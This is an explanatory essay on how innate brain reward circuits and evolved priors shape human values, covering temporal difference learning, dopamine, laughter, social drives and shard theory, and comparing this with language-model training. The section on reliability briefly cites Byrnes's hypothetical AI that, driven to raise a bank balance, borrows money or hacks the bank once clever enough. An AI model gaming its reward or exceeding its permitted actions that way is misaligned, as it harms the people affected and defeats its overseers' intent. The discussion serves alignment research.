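# Innate reward circuitry and evolved priors as guides for human value learning, and whether AI training can replace them

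## The question and the background it needs

Value learning is the process by which a person or a machine comes to care about some things more than others. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) treats values as systematic preferences, criteria that lead someone to pick the same kinds of options repeatedly. A newborn has very few of an adult's particular preferences, such as loyalty to a friend, pride in a trade or a dislike of lying, which come with experience.

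People's experiences differ enormously. A child in a herding family and a child in a high-rise flat eat different food, speak different languages and admire different people, and each grows attached to things the other has never heard of. Yet most people come to care about food, family, friends and their standing in the eyes of others. One explanation for this similarity is that the genome fixes signals that push everyone's learning in similar directions. These signals are generated mostly in two evolutionarily old parts of the brain, the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, groups the two regions under the name "steering subsystem" and treats them as the trainer of the rest of the brain. Other researchers give more weight to general learning, inherited biases or culture.

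The puzzle bears on artificial intelligence because engineers now train systems that also acquire preferences, and those systems have no hypothalamus. An argument that AI values are therefore less dependable has four premises:

1. Humans share a set of hardwired signals, such as the pleasure of sweetness and the pain of a burn.
2. These signals make the values that people learn predictable, even across very different upbringings.
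3. The AI systems that engineers train today lack such signals.
4. Without them, AI systems form values less reliably than people do, unless something else stands in, such as a training objective or a built-in reward module.

Any of these premises could be false. Besides similar brainstems, nearly all humans share a childhood spent dependent on adults, among other people, in bodies that need food. These circumstances might produce similar values with little help from innate signals. The last premise also doesn't follow from the other three. Hardwired signals may make human values predictable, but other things might also make values predictable, such as training on billions of human sentences. Heylighen agrees that language models have only "acquired preferences", and he thinks these lack the persistence of biological values. But he finds the absence of innate preferences reassuring, because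 he thinks the appetite for dominance comes from competition under natural selection, which language models have not undergone. His argument addresses the fear that models will seek dominance, but leaves open whether the preferences they do acquire will last.

### Evolution as a slow search, learning as a fast one

Evolution and learning both shape the brain, but on very different timescales. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes them as two nested loops. In the outer loop, which runs over generations, genomes that produce more offspring become more common. In the inner loop, which runs over one lifetime, an animal adjusts the connections in its brain in response to experience. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the animal learns whatever maximises its innate rewards, while mutation and selection determine the next generation's innate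 rewards, along with the layout and starting strengths of its neural connections.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem. Call the rule that scores what happens to a learner, and so drives what it learns to do, its reward function, r. The best reward function is then

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the whole life history of an agent that learns from r in some environment, F(h) is the fitness of that history (roughly, its reproductive success), and E takes the average over the environments the agent might be born into. The agent itself only ever receives r. Fitness enters through the choice of r and nowhere else.

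Rewards for survival and reproduction would arrive far too late to teach a young animal anything, as the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone points out in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Evolution has instead produced intermediate rewards for food and warmth, and also for play and exploration. Heylighen gives the example of a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Such signals are fallible, because some sweet fruit is poisonous too, and selection corrects only the mistakes that animals make systematically.

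The outer loop can also pass on only a limited amount of information. Zador estimates that the human genome holds at most about 1 gigabyte. The brain has around 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, and specifying the target of each connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need some 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. He estimates the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more; *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates five to six for the cortex. The genome therefore has no room for a list of finished values and must encode rules for growing a brain. Short rules can still encode substantial ability. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small network to generate the connection strengths of a network 322 times its size. The large network then recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own, compared with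 about 98% for one trained in the ordinary way.

Selection also favours learning quickly. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer models a childhood in which every failure carries some chance of death. A child's chance of surviving is then the product of its chances at each moment, so a slow start lowers fitness even if the adult ends up just as competent.

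Ordinary AI training has no close counterpart to this arrangement. Developers choose an objective and train on it. Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that they do not run an outer search over learning processes that each start from scratch and continue for a long lifetime before the next adjustment.

### A primary reward, a learned value and an evolved prior

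The hypothalamus, a small region under the thalamus made up of many distinct clusters of neurons, links the nervous system to the hormonal system through the pituitary gland. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing and heartbeat. Its upper part, the midbrain, contains a fast visual centre (the superior colliculus) and many of the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Together the two regions make up less than a tenth of the human brain by Byrnes's count. When an animal is undernourished, for example, circuits in these regions produce the sensation of hunger, start sending the cortex reward signals when the animal gets food, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

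A small girl likes sugar, loves the bakery on her street and has looked at faces since birth. Each of these illustrates a different kind of influence on what she will care about.

Her liking for sugar rests on a primary reward, which is strictly a signal in her brain, fixed by the genome, and not the sugar itself. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* reports that newborns make more of the facial expressions associated with liking when given a sucrose solution than when given water or a bitter solution. In *The sweet tooth of infancy*, a study of 319 mothers and infants, the babies on average preferred a sweet solution to water at three, six and twelve months. The preference was mild and steady, at 0.56 at three months and 0.58 at twelve on a scale where 0.5 means indifference. Early diet seems to have little effect on it. Of ten intervention studies covered in *Sweetness preference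 and its impact on energy intake and body weight*, seven found that early exposure to sweet tastes had no effect on what children later ate, though the studies varied a good deal.

Her love of the bakery is a learned value, since her genome contains nothing about that shop. In the simplest account, the bakery predicts sugar, and the prediction becomes rewarding in its own right. Singh and colleagues distinguish such acquired rewards from primary ones by whether they fade when the primary reward stops accompanying them. By this test curiosity is primary. Hungry rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new space, and the chance to explore stays rewarding without further pairing with food. So primary rewards need not serve an immediate bodily need.

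Her attention to faces comes from an evolved prior, an inherited bias in what a brain attends to or learns easily. The prior is not itself a reward. Newborns turn towards three dark dots on a bright oval, and infant monkeys that grew up without seeing any faces still responded more strongly to pictures of faces than to other objects, according to *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*. The bias fills the girl's early experience with people, but it does not determine whom she will love, and she has to learn each particular face. Researchers dispute what exactly she inherits. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* proposes that newborns have no face detector and merely prefer certain general features that faces happen to have, such as more detail in the upper half of a pattern. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* reports that by three months the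 preference for top-heavy patterns has gone and only the preference for faces remains.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a bias is only a prior or also involves a primary reward. A baby's gaze looks the same whether the brainstem simply turns the eyes towards faces, which is a prior, or also makes looking at them rewarding, which adds a primary reward.

### The reward prediction error

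The step from sugar to bakery has a standard mathematical description. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards, and one of its main algorithms, temporal difference learning, gives each situation a value V: the total reward the learner expects from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. After every step the learner compares what happened with what it expected:

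δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received during the step, V(now) is the value of the situation the learner is leaving, V(next) is the value of the situation it enters, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error. The learner then adds a fraction α of δ to V(now).

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and food with reward r = 1 always follows. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Because nothing predicts the light, the value of the time before it stays at about 0.

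| Trial | V(light) before the trial | δ when the light comes on | δ when the food is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The same, but no food comes | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

On the first trial the food is a surprise, so δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial the light produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the food produces an error of only 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. With repetition the error moves from the food to the light. Once the learner fully expects the food, the error is negative if the food doesn't come.

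Dopamine neurons in monkeys follow much the same pattern as this table. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount the 1997 study by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, in which 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more for an unexpected reward or for a cue that predicted one, did not change for a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. In later work, artificially stimulating dopamine neurons made rats learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored, which showed that the signal can cause learning. Some findings now challenge the theory. Some dopamine neurons do not follow the pattern, and dopamine also supports learning when no reward is involved. Another weakness is that the standard theory leaves the fraction α free, whereas *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*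 ties the speed of learning to the time between rewards.

The important term for value learning is r. The equation explains how value spreads from food to a light, or from sugar to a bakery, but r has to come from outside it. If r is zero everywhere and every V starts at zero, δ is zero at every step and the learner never comes to prefer anything. The genome supplies r in animals, and engineers supply it in AI.

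### How engineers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and its training starts with pretraining. The network processes a vast amount of human writing and, at each point, assigns a probability p to every possible next word or word fragment. Its penalty is −log p for the one that actually came next, which is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Training adjusts billions of connection strengths to lower the average penalty. Grimmer notes that current models often train on trillions of these fragments, while a research competition meant to match a child's exposure to language allows 100 million words. Pretraining is imitative learning, in which a system learns to act by predicting what people would say or do. The model learns human judgements of value as well as grammar and facts, because the text is full of them. The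 penalty does not depend on what happens to the model.

The next stage is training on preferences. People or other AI systems compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to match those judgements. In a common version, the reward model gives each answer a score s and predicts that answer A will beat answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly. Heylighen explains that this stage cannot replace pretraining because people could never judge enough answers to teach a model language and facts from nothing.

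In the third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks, the reward comes from checking the result, such as whether a maths answer matches the known solution, a program passes its tests, or an agent completes its task. Engineers usually write these checks themselves, but *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) used a model to write them. An outer loop proposed reward functions, an inner loop trained agents on them, and the outer loop was rewarded for how well those agents performed. Over successive rounds, average performance rose on two sets of maths problems and on a text-based household game. This process resembles the evolutionary search over r, but it is smaller and faster, and it selects for task success instead of fitness. It is less clear how much of a model's character comes from this stage. Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*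 (2026) that the abilities of language models come overwhelmingly from imitation. The more task training developers add, the less safely anyone can infer a model's values from the text it was first trained on.

These stages narrow what the third premise can mean. Language models do have reward functions during part of their training, but these are not fixed by a genome or driven by the state of a living body. They also normally stop shaping the model before release, when developers freeze its connections, whereas hunger, pain and company shape a person's learning until death.

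### Four senses of reliability

Reliability of value formation is how far similar training yields the same values, and it has four senses that can come apart.

One test is to train the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random numbers it starts from, and check whether both copies end up with the same values. The nearest human case is a pair of identical twins who grow up together. A stricter test is whether the values stay the same after small changes in training, such as a different order of documents or a few thousand altered examples. The upbringings of the herder's child and the child in the flat differ by far more than that, which is why their agreement about family and friends is striking.

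Values that form consistently may still fail in new situations. Someone who has been honest among neighbours may not be honest with a stranger's money in a foreign city, and a model that answers questions truthfully may behave differently when it manages a company's accounts.

The remaining sense is stability under further optimization: whether the values survive when the learner becomes more capable, or when someone keeps pushing its reward upwards. The usual failure is described by Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less trustworthy once people make it a target. Sweetness was a fair guide to nourishing food until manufacturers could add it to anything. Byrnes argues that an AI with a built-in drive to raise a bank balance would work well for a while, then fail catastrophically once it became clever enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. Every training run might well produce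 the same system, so consistency across runs would not reveal the problem.

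## The view that a detailed hardwired reward function steers lifetime learning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has an unusually detailed account of where r, the reward in temporal difference learning, comes from in people. He thinks the genome supplies a long list of specific rules that determine what feels good or bad and when. He estimates that this innate reward function would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode (a program sketched in ordinary words) and that an adult's desires would take millions or billions. An adult may want to see Lisbon or outdo a particular cousin. No innate rule mentions either, but *Two subsystems* traces every human motivation back to the steering subsystem, "no exceptions". On Byrnes's account, a hunger striker's wish for freedom ultimately has the same source as the wish to eat, though the striker might attribute the first to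 reason and the second to the body.

Adam Marblestone reached part of this view earlier. In 2016 he proposed that evolution built many highly specific cost functions into the brain to train different parts of the cortex. A cost function is a rule that scores a network's errors, like the penalty in pretraining. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone recalls the proposal and argues that AI researchers have largely mastered a learning machine's architecture and learning rule but have neglected the signals that train it. He thinks neuroscience may still reveal surprising things about those signals, and that Byrnes has the broad picture right. Marblestone's 2016 proposal claims less than Byrnes's. A cost function can score predictions as well as rewards, so the proposal could be true even if no circuit in the hypothalamus makes people care about their friends.

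### What is learned and what is fixed

The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few smaller areas. According to *Two subsystems*, these areas learn from scratch, meaning that their connections start out more or less random and their early output is not useful to the animal. The genome still fixes a great deal about them, including which areas connect to which and how fast each one learns. These settings are evolved priors, so Byrnes's account relies on both priors and rewards. Experience supplies the content, such as what a street looks like or what a debt is.

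Marblestone holds that other regions, such as the pallidum, contribute to the steering subsystem along with the hypothalamus and brainstem. The subsystem's connections change a little over a lifetime, but far less than those of the cortex. Byrnes compares its contents to what programmers call business logic, code that spells out particular real-world requirements, such as which form a company must attach to its tax return in Texas. The brain's equivalent might include a rule for which muscles to contract when vomiting and another that makes leaning over a precipice feel bad.

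Some of these rules act without any learning. When a dark shape expands above a mouse, a circuit in the brainstem makes the mouse run. The circuit has to work the first time, because a mouse that had to learn about hawks from experience would seldom survive. Other rules train the learning subsystem. The cortex follows much the same plan in squirrels and people, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek the good opinion of others. Byrnes attributes most of the difference to reward, much as one learning program can master either chess or Go depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

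The two subsystems also need separate senses. The mouse's escape circuit can't rely on the visual cortex, because the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will learn to respond to dark shapes. Instead, the genome builds a cruder visual system in the superior colliculus and connects it to the escape circuit. Byrnes argues that both systems are useful, disagreeing with the neuroscientist David Linden, who regards the duplication as clumsy design. A hardwired detector can trigger a hardwired response from birth, while a learned one can recognize things the genome couldn't anticipate, such as the smell of an individual tree.

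This division resembles the "triune brain" of the 1960s and 1970s, Paul MacLean's theory that evolution stacked an emotional brain on top of a reptilian one and then added the neocortex. Neuroscientists have abandoned that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes rejects it too. In his version, both subsystems are ancient, have grown more elaborate together, and work closely together, with no struggle between reason and instinct. He still thinks that flexible behaviour requires a very large learning subsystem. The part of the brain that includes the cortex and striatum makes up 87% of brain volume in humans and 79% in chimpanzees, but 22% in frogs.

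Byrnes argues for specifically social rewards by pointing to people who seem to lack some of them. High-functioning sociopaths, he says, understand the world, carry out elaborate plans and can correctly say what is honourable, but are not moved by it. He infers that intelligence alone does not produce moral motivation. If someone insists that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, and you keep asking why, they can only persuade you by appealing to something you already find motivating. He thinks social drives play that part for ethics. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, as it rests partly on his own acquaintance with a few sociopaths. Also, a person with every reward intact might turn out the same way if they learned unusually little from other people's distress.

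### How a thought assessor works

Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. On Byrnes's account, the shame comes largely from a negative reward from the steering subsystem. But that subsystem has no representation of a scientist or of admiration. Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor, the thought assessor, translates thoughts into terms the innate circuits can use.

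1. **A thought occurs.** She passes the shop and pictures herself eating a bun. A thought, for Byrnes, is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex, and it may be a perception, a memory or a plan.
2. **The assessors make forecasts.** There may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, and each receives signals from the cortex and predicts one signal in the steering subsystem. One predicts a sweet taste, another goosebumps, another tears. One predicts valence, the brain's overall estimate of whether the thought is good or bad. Suppose the sweetness assessor forecasts 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.
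3. **The steering subsystem responds.** It combines the forecasts with its own information about hunger, pain and taste. It then triggers reactions such as salivation and settles the actual valence. If the valence is high, the thought persists and begins to control her movements, so she goes in. If it is low, the thought fades and a different one takes its place.
4. **The assessors learn from the outcome.** The bun turns out to be savoury, so no sweetness arrives, and the error is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The assessor's connections from the neurons that were active during the thought weaken, and it will forecast less sweetness next time. A sweet bun would have given an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and strengthened them slightly.

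The forecasts in the second step reduce even a complicated thought to a list of entries that mean the same thing in every human brain. The steering subsystem can act on "sweetness likely" without any concept of a bakery. It can also act before the sweetness arrives by treating the forecast as correct, which is why just thinking of food can make a person's mouth water.

At other times the steering subsystem overrides the forecast of valence. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats learned that a cue meant an unpleasantly salty drink. When researchers later made the rats short of salt, they were drawn to the cue before they had tasted the drink in their new condition. A learner with a single stored value for the cue would have kept avoiding it. Byrnes proposes that a separate assessor forecast the taste of salt, and the steering subsystem combined that forecast with the body's need. The result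 doesn't prove that thought assessors exist, because an animal that remembered what the cue brought could also have reconsidered it when its needs changed.

Learned values can override the innate rewards that shaped them. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug for fear of becoming addicted. The drug would bring reward, but the person has learned to see taking it as bad. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function. So innate rewards guide what people come to want without fully determining what they do.

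### Laughter, from tickling to a joke

Children laugh before they have learned much. Many biologists regard laughter as a signal of play. Young animals get useful practice from mock fights, but a mock fight can turn into a real one, so it helps to signal that the attack isn't serious. Dogs bow to each other. Rats chirp at about 50 kHz, too high for humans to hear, when they play or when scientists tickle them. *Laughing, Tickling, and the Evolution of Speech and Self* traces human laughter to the laboured breathing of rough play, which survives in the panting laugh of chimpanzees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* presents the idea that humour itself developed from mock aggression among apes, alongside three older theories.

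*A Theory of Laughter* (2023) adds to this evolutionary story a rule that Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem runs: if there is some evidence of danger and, at the same time, stronger evidence of safety, then laugh, and feel more energetic and less worried. "Evidence" means signals in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which may not match what a person consciously believes. Danger corresponds roughly to whatever speeds up the heart, and safety to whatever calms the body.

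When a father tickles a baby's neck, the unexpected touch on a vulnerable spot sets off an innate startle while his familiar presence signals safety, and the baby laughs. On this account, people can't tickle themselves or startle themselves with their own voice because the brain expects the sensation. Tickling that goes too far stops being fun because the danger signal grows strong enough to cancel the safety signal, and the child pushes the hand away.

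Learning then widens the range of things that can trigger the rule. Each time the baby laughs, a thought assessor can learn to predict laughter from whatever the baby was perceiving, so that soon the sight of wiggling fingers is enough to make the baby laugh. As the child grows up, embarrassment, confusion and threats to social standing also start to speed up the heart, and friendly company starts to calm it, so a teasing remark between friends can trigger laughter too.

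Byrnes analyses a joke that came top in a survey of the world's funniest. One of two hunters collapses in the woods, and the other phones the emergency services to say that his friend is dead. The operator tells him to make sure, and he fires a shot. In a medical emergency "make sure he's dead" means check, but on a hunting trip it means finish off the animal. The listener's mind flips between the two readings several times in a moment, and only the emergency reading raises the heart rate. Bodily arousal takes perhaps a second or two to fade, so the danger and safety signals overlap and the listener laughs. The same rule operated in the baby, but here the signals come from thoughts that depend on language and a knowledge of hunting.

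The account fits the fact that most laughter has little to do with humour. When the psychologist Robert Provine's assistants recorded the remarks that came just before people laughed in public, they judged only 10 to 20% of them even remotely humorous. Rats without a cortex still play much as other rats do, which suggests that the core of play lies in older circuits, though Byrnes found no direct measurement of their laughter. The account's weakness is that a theorist can stretch "danger" and "safety" to fit almost any joke. Byrnes expects critics to accuse him of special pleading and unfalsifiability and calls the charge "totally fair". His original rule also required evidence of a social situation, partly because Provine had found laughter to be thirty times rarer among people who are alone. A reader with autism found that condition puzzling, and Byrnes later dropped it. He had concluded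 that such evidence is often absent in autistic people, so his rule implied, absurdly, that they should never laugh.

### Rewards for thinking

Most reward functions in AI depend only on what an agent does and what happens in the world. *Reward Function Design* calls these "behaviorist" rewards. Byrnes thinks human social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking. A behaviorist reward has the form r = R(s, a), where s is the state of the world and a is the action. A reward that depends on thought has the form r = R(s, a, h), where h is the activity inside the learner, as the thought assessors read it. Curiosity rewards in artificial systems already depend on internal activity in a similar way, since how surprising an event is depends on what the system had predicted.

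*Social drives 1* (2025) explains why a brain might need such rewards, using the example of a large spider. A circuit in the brainstem can detect a spider in plain view and issue a negative reward, but no innate circuit can detect one behind you. If the negative reward came only from seeing spiders, you would learn to close your eyes for relief. Your fear might spread at first to the thought of an unseen spider, but it would weaken each time you had the thought and no negative reward followed. A thought assessor prevents this by triggering a real negative reward whenever you believe a spider is near. Byrnes adds that the assessor learns mainly while you are attending to your senses. Imagining a spider uses the assessor's forecasts without correcting them, so it does not weaken the fear.

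The same mechanism can produce pleasure from a new thought alone. You might realise an hour after a conversation that a puzzling remark was a compliment, and feel the reward then.

Marblestone's clearest evidence that a brain can generate rewards through internal comparison comes from songbirds. In his Asterisk essay he describes how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the remembered version. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals and the song stays fixed. An animal can therefore reward itself for matching a standard it has learned, and the reward can depend on who is listening. But matching a sound is very different from human loyalty or shame, and a bird's brain is very different from a human's.

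### Compassion, pride and the social circuit

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) describes Byrnes's most ambitious proposal, a circuit that would make people care about one another. In this circuit, innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that roughly means "thinking of another person". Thought assessors learn to switch on the same signal when someone thinks of a person who is absent.

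For a fraction of a second, this signal draws attention away from the sensations of your own body. The parts of the cortex that represent feelings can then settle on whatever fits the person you are looking at. Suppose Zoe is a bullying boss. One assessor has learned from past meetings that seeing her predicts stress for you. Another has learned only that representations of stress in your cortex go with actual stress in your body. When Zoe looks anxious, the idea of stress becomes active in your cortex because it fits her, and the second assessor responds to it. The steering subsystem, which also receives the signal for "another person", can treat that response as information about Zoe. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, but cautions that you need not consciously take Zoe's point of view.

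Two further quantities turn the reading into a reward. One is an innate setting that runs from enemy to friend. The other is a brief burst of bodily arousal, which tracks how important the encounter feels. His diagrams reduce to a rough formula:

reward ≈ f × a × p

Here p is how pleased (positive) or displeased (negative) the other person seems, f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and a is the size of the burst of arousal. If a friend (f = 0.8) is visibly in pain (p = −1) and the encounter matters moderately (a = 0.5), the reward is −0.4 and you feel bad. If f is −0.8, the reward is +0.4 and seeing the same pain feels good.

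*Social drives 1* then sorts the rewards from this one circuit into four kinds, based on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend, or someone you admire** | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: their being pleased with you feels good and their disapproval feels bad |
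| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good and their happiness feels bad | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

Approval Reward doesn't need a separate circuit. The existing circuit responds strongly when somebody turns to face you, meets your eye or calls your name, and at those moments they are nearly always thinking about you. You therefore learn to want them to feel pleased while thinking of you. The strength of this desire depends on arousal, so a compliment from an intimidating boss means more than the same words from a stranger. Byrnes had earlier tied the effect to how much you admire the person, but changed his mind because he thought arousal fitted everyday experience better.

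Compassion is the most direct product of Sympathy Reward. A friend's relief feels good to you, so you learn to value whatever brings it about. But you can also stop feeling bad about a friend's pain by looking away, deciding that the friend is doing fine, or coming to see them as an enemy or as less than a person. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever keep paying attention to someone's suffering. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine others admiring your kindness. He also uses Approval Reward to explain why helping someone often leaves the helper feeling better than before the trouble began.

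On this account, pride is Approval Reward without an audience. Imagining that your friends can see you doing something they admire gives a faint version of the pleasure of impressing them. This is so easy that Byrnes guesses a typical person may do it 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. This mechanism would also explain why people follow norms when nobody will find out, at least in the short term. The thought of breaking a norm is enough like past experiences of disapproval to feel bad, even to someone quite sure they won't be caught.

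Norm-following comes from wanting the approval of particular people. Byrnes observes that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, whose opinions matter little to them. Punishing people who break norms is harder to explain this way. Scolding a liar wins you approval only if your friends already take scolding as a sign that you value honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes suggests that it began with ordinary anger at people who get in your way. Once everybody had noticed that people get angry at what they dislike, people could show their values, and win approval, by getting angry. He has not worked out in detail how someone who gets in your way shifts from friend to enemy.

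Approval Reward is a weak guide to which norms a person will adopt. The same drive can make someone honest in one circle and ruthless in another. If Byrnes is right, the circuit makes people predictably care about their standing with those they admire, but the group determines what earns good standing. Sympathy Reward constrains the outcome more because it depends on whether others seem happy or in pain, whatever the group's norms. People can also gain standing through fear, for which Byrnes sketches a separate "drive to feel feared".

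### The missing neurons

Byrnes is more confident in some parts of this theory than in others. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he describes the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the learned predictors, as "rock-solid" in his own mind. He feels "pretty good" about the idea that shifts of attention let the brain read other people's feelings. He calls the particular social circuits much newer and more speculative, and "oversimplified at best". He does not present these judgements as the consensus of neuroscience.

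A reasonable objection is that nobody has identified these circuits in a human brain. Byrnes cannot say which neurons signal "thinking of another person" or set the scale from enemy to friend, though he guesses that they lie in the middle part of the hypothalamus. Even laughter, which he treats as an easy case, has no confirmed controller. One candidate is the parvafox nucleus, a small cluster of cells at the side of the hypothalamus. Destroying it in rats reduced their laughter to less than a tenth. But experiments that stimulated the cells point to a role in defence, and the destruction may have damaged neighbouring neurons that matter more. Helpful behaviour in animals doesn't settle the question either. Rats will free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly towards it, which looks like the work of a compassion circuit, but Byrnes concedes that a simpler rule, such as a primary reward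 for hearing another rat's happy squeak, might also explain this.

Byrnes replies that we should expect the neurons to be unidentified at this stage. He believes that the hypothalamus and brainstem hold between several hundred and a few thousand small groups of neurons whose connections the genome specifies, and that many of them remain unstudied. Experimenters have found hypothalamic circuits in mice for loneliness and mating, and cell atlases show an unusual variety of cell types in these regions. These findings make circuits of this general kind plausible, but they provide little evidence about whether human friendship depends on the specific circuit he proposes. The theory's match with everyday experience is also weaker support than it seems, because he developed the theory largely by reflecting on that experience.

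The proposal gives experimenters places to look. They could trace the connections that lead out of the brainstem's face detector and test each target as a candidate for the "another person" signal. For laughter, they could start from the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that contains neurons involved in rat laughter, and trace backwards to the cells that control it. A connectome, or complete wiring diagram, would speed up both searches, and Byrnes thinks one for the mouse could arrive within years. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says he needs such data to ground his "armchair hypothesizing". Marblestone, however, thinks the mapping projects would probably take more than a few years to produce useful results, and that testing the theory without a more unified map of the brain would be a somewhat unfocused search.

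One of Byrnes's predictions could be tested without any map. People with weak arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should react little to someone glimpsed across a room but still react to direct eye contact. Their circuit would fire mostly when others are thinking about them, so they should care more about admiration, relative to compassion, than other people do. Byrnes had not checked this when he proposed it, and he considers it weak because many other things probably affect the balance between the two drives.

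## The view that crude rewards and general learning are enough

Byrnes's circuit for friendship needs a signal for "another person", a scale from enemy to friend and a measure of arousal. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner suspect that something as crude as a smile detector could serve much of the same purpose. They published shard theory in 2022, when Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University and Turner a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. A shard is a learned value in the form of a habit. Past rewards build up its influence on a person's decisions, and certain situations activate it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. When the friend is next nearby, those thoughts come more easily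 and the person is inclined to spend time with the friend again.

The theory makes three assumptions about the brain:

1. The cortex learns from scratch, as it does on Byrnes's account.
2. The brain builds a model of the world by learning to predict its own sensory input, much as a language model does with text.
3. The brain also learns by reinforcement. When a reward arrives, it strengthens whatever activity led up to the reward. Researchers call this step credit assignment.

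Byrnes could accept most of this, but he disagrees about how much the genome adds. Pope and Turner allow for innate nudges, such as towards friendship or eating when hungry, although critics have called shard theory a blank-slate view. They think human values differ from those of chimpanzees mainly because the human brain is a larger version of the same learner in a different environment, and that the nudges barely had to change. On AXRP, an interview podcast about AI safety, Pope explains that the genome lays out the cortex before birth but that the layout contains little information about behaviour. Genes can still influence what a person learns well. Mathematical ability, for example, is partly heritable, and the theory's defenders suggest that genes may tune the learning settings of the regions that usually end up doing mathematics, which would make the influence an evolved prior rather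 than a reward.

### From a sip of juice to caring about juice

Pope and Turner explain how a shard grows by imagining a baby whose genome has built a single reward circuit. The circuit receives signals from her taste buds and body, and produces a reward when she is hungry and there is sugar on her tongue. It can't detect juice, a pouch or a kitchen.

At first the baby has no model of the world. She happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it, the circuit produces a reward, and she becomes more likely to do the same again. She has learned a reflex that moves her arm towards a pouch in the centre of her view but does nothing if the pouch is behind her.

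Prediction gradually gives her a rough model of the room, including things out of sight. One day she believes there is juice behind her and happens to turn around. Seeing the pouch triggers her old reflex to grab it, she drinks, and the reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. After many such episodes, she turns because she believes the juice is there. Her behaviour now depends on a concept in her model of the world, although the reward circuit still responds only to sugar and hunger.

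Next she learns crude planning. Movements that she predicts will bring juice into view tend to end in reward, so she gets more reward if she checks a movement against her model before making it. By this time she has other shards too, perhaps one for friendly adults. A baby who kept turning from the juice to an adult and back would reach neither, so learning favours settling on one plan. Pope and Turner compare the choice of plan to bidding, in which each shard makes some plans more likely and others less. They don't picture shards as little people, and say that most pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat does.

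The reward strengthened the activity that led the baby to drink. That activity included the concept of a juice pouch but not the concept of her own sugar circuit, which she had never heard of, so credit assignment could not attach her habit to the circuit. If as an adult she could have a wire in her brain that stimulated the circuit directly, she would predict that she would drink less juice with it, and her juice shard would count against the plan. Pope and Turner think this is one reason people usually don't want such a wire. For the same reason, a person would refuse a pill that made them 10% more comfortable with murder.

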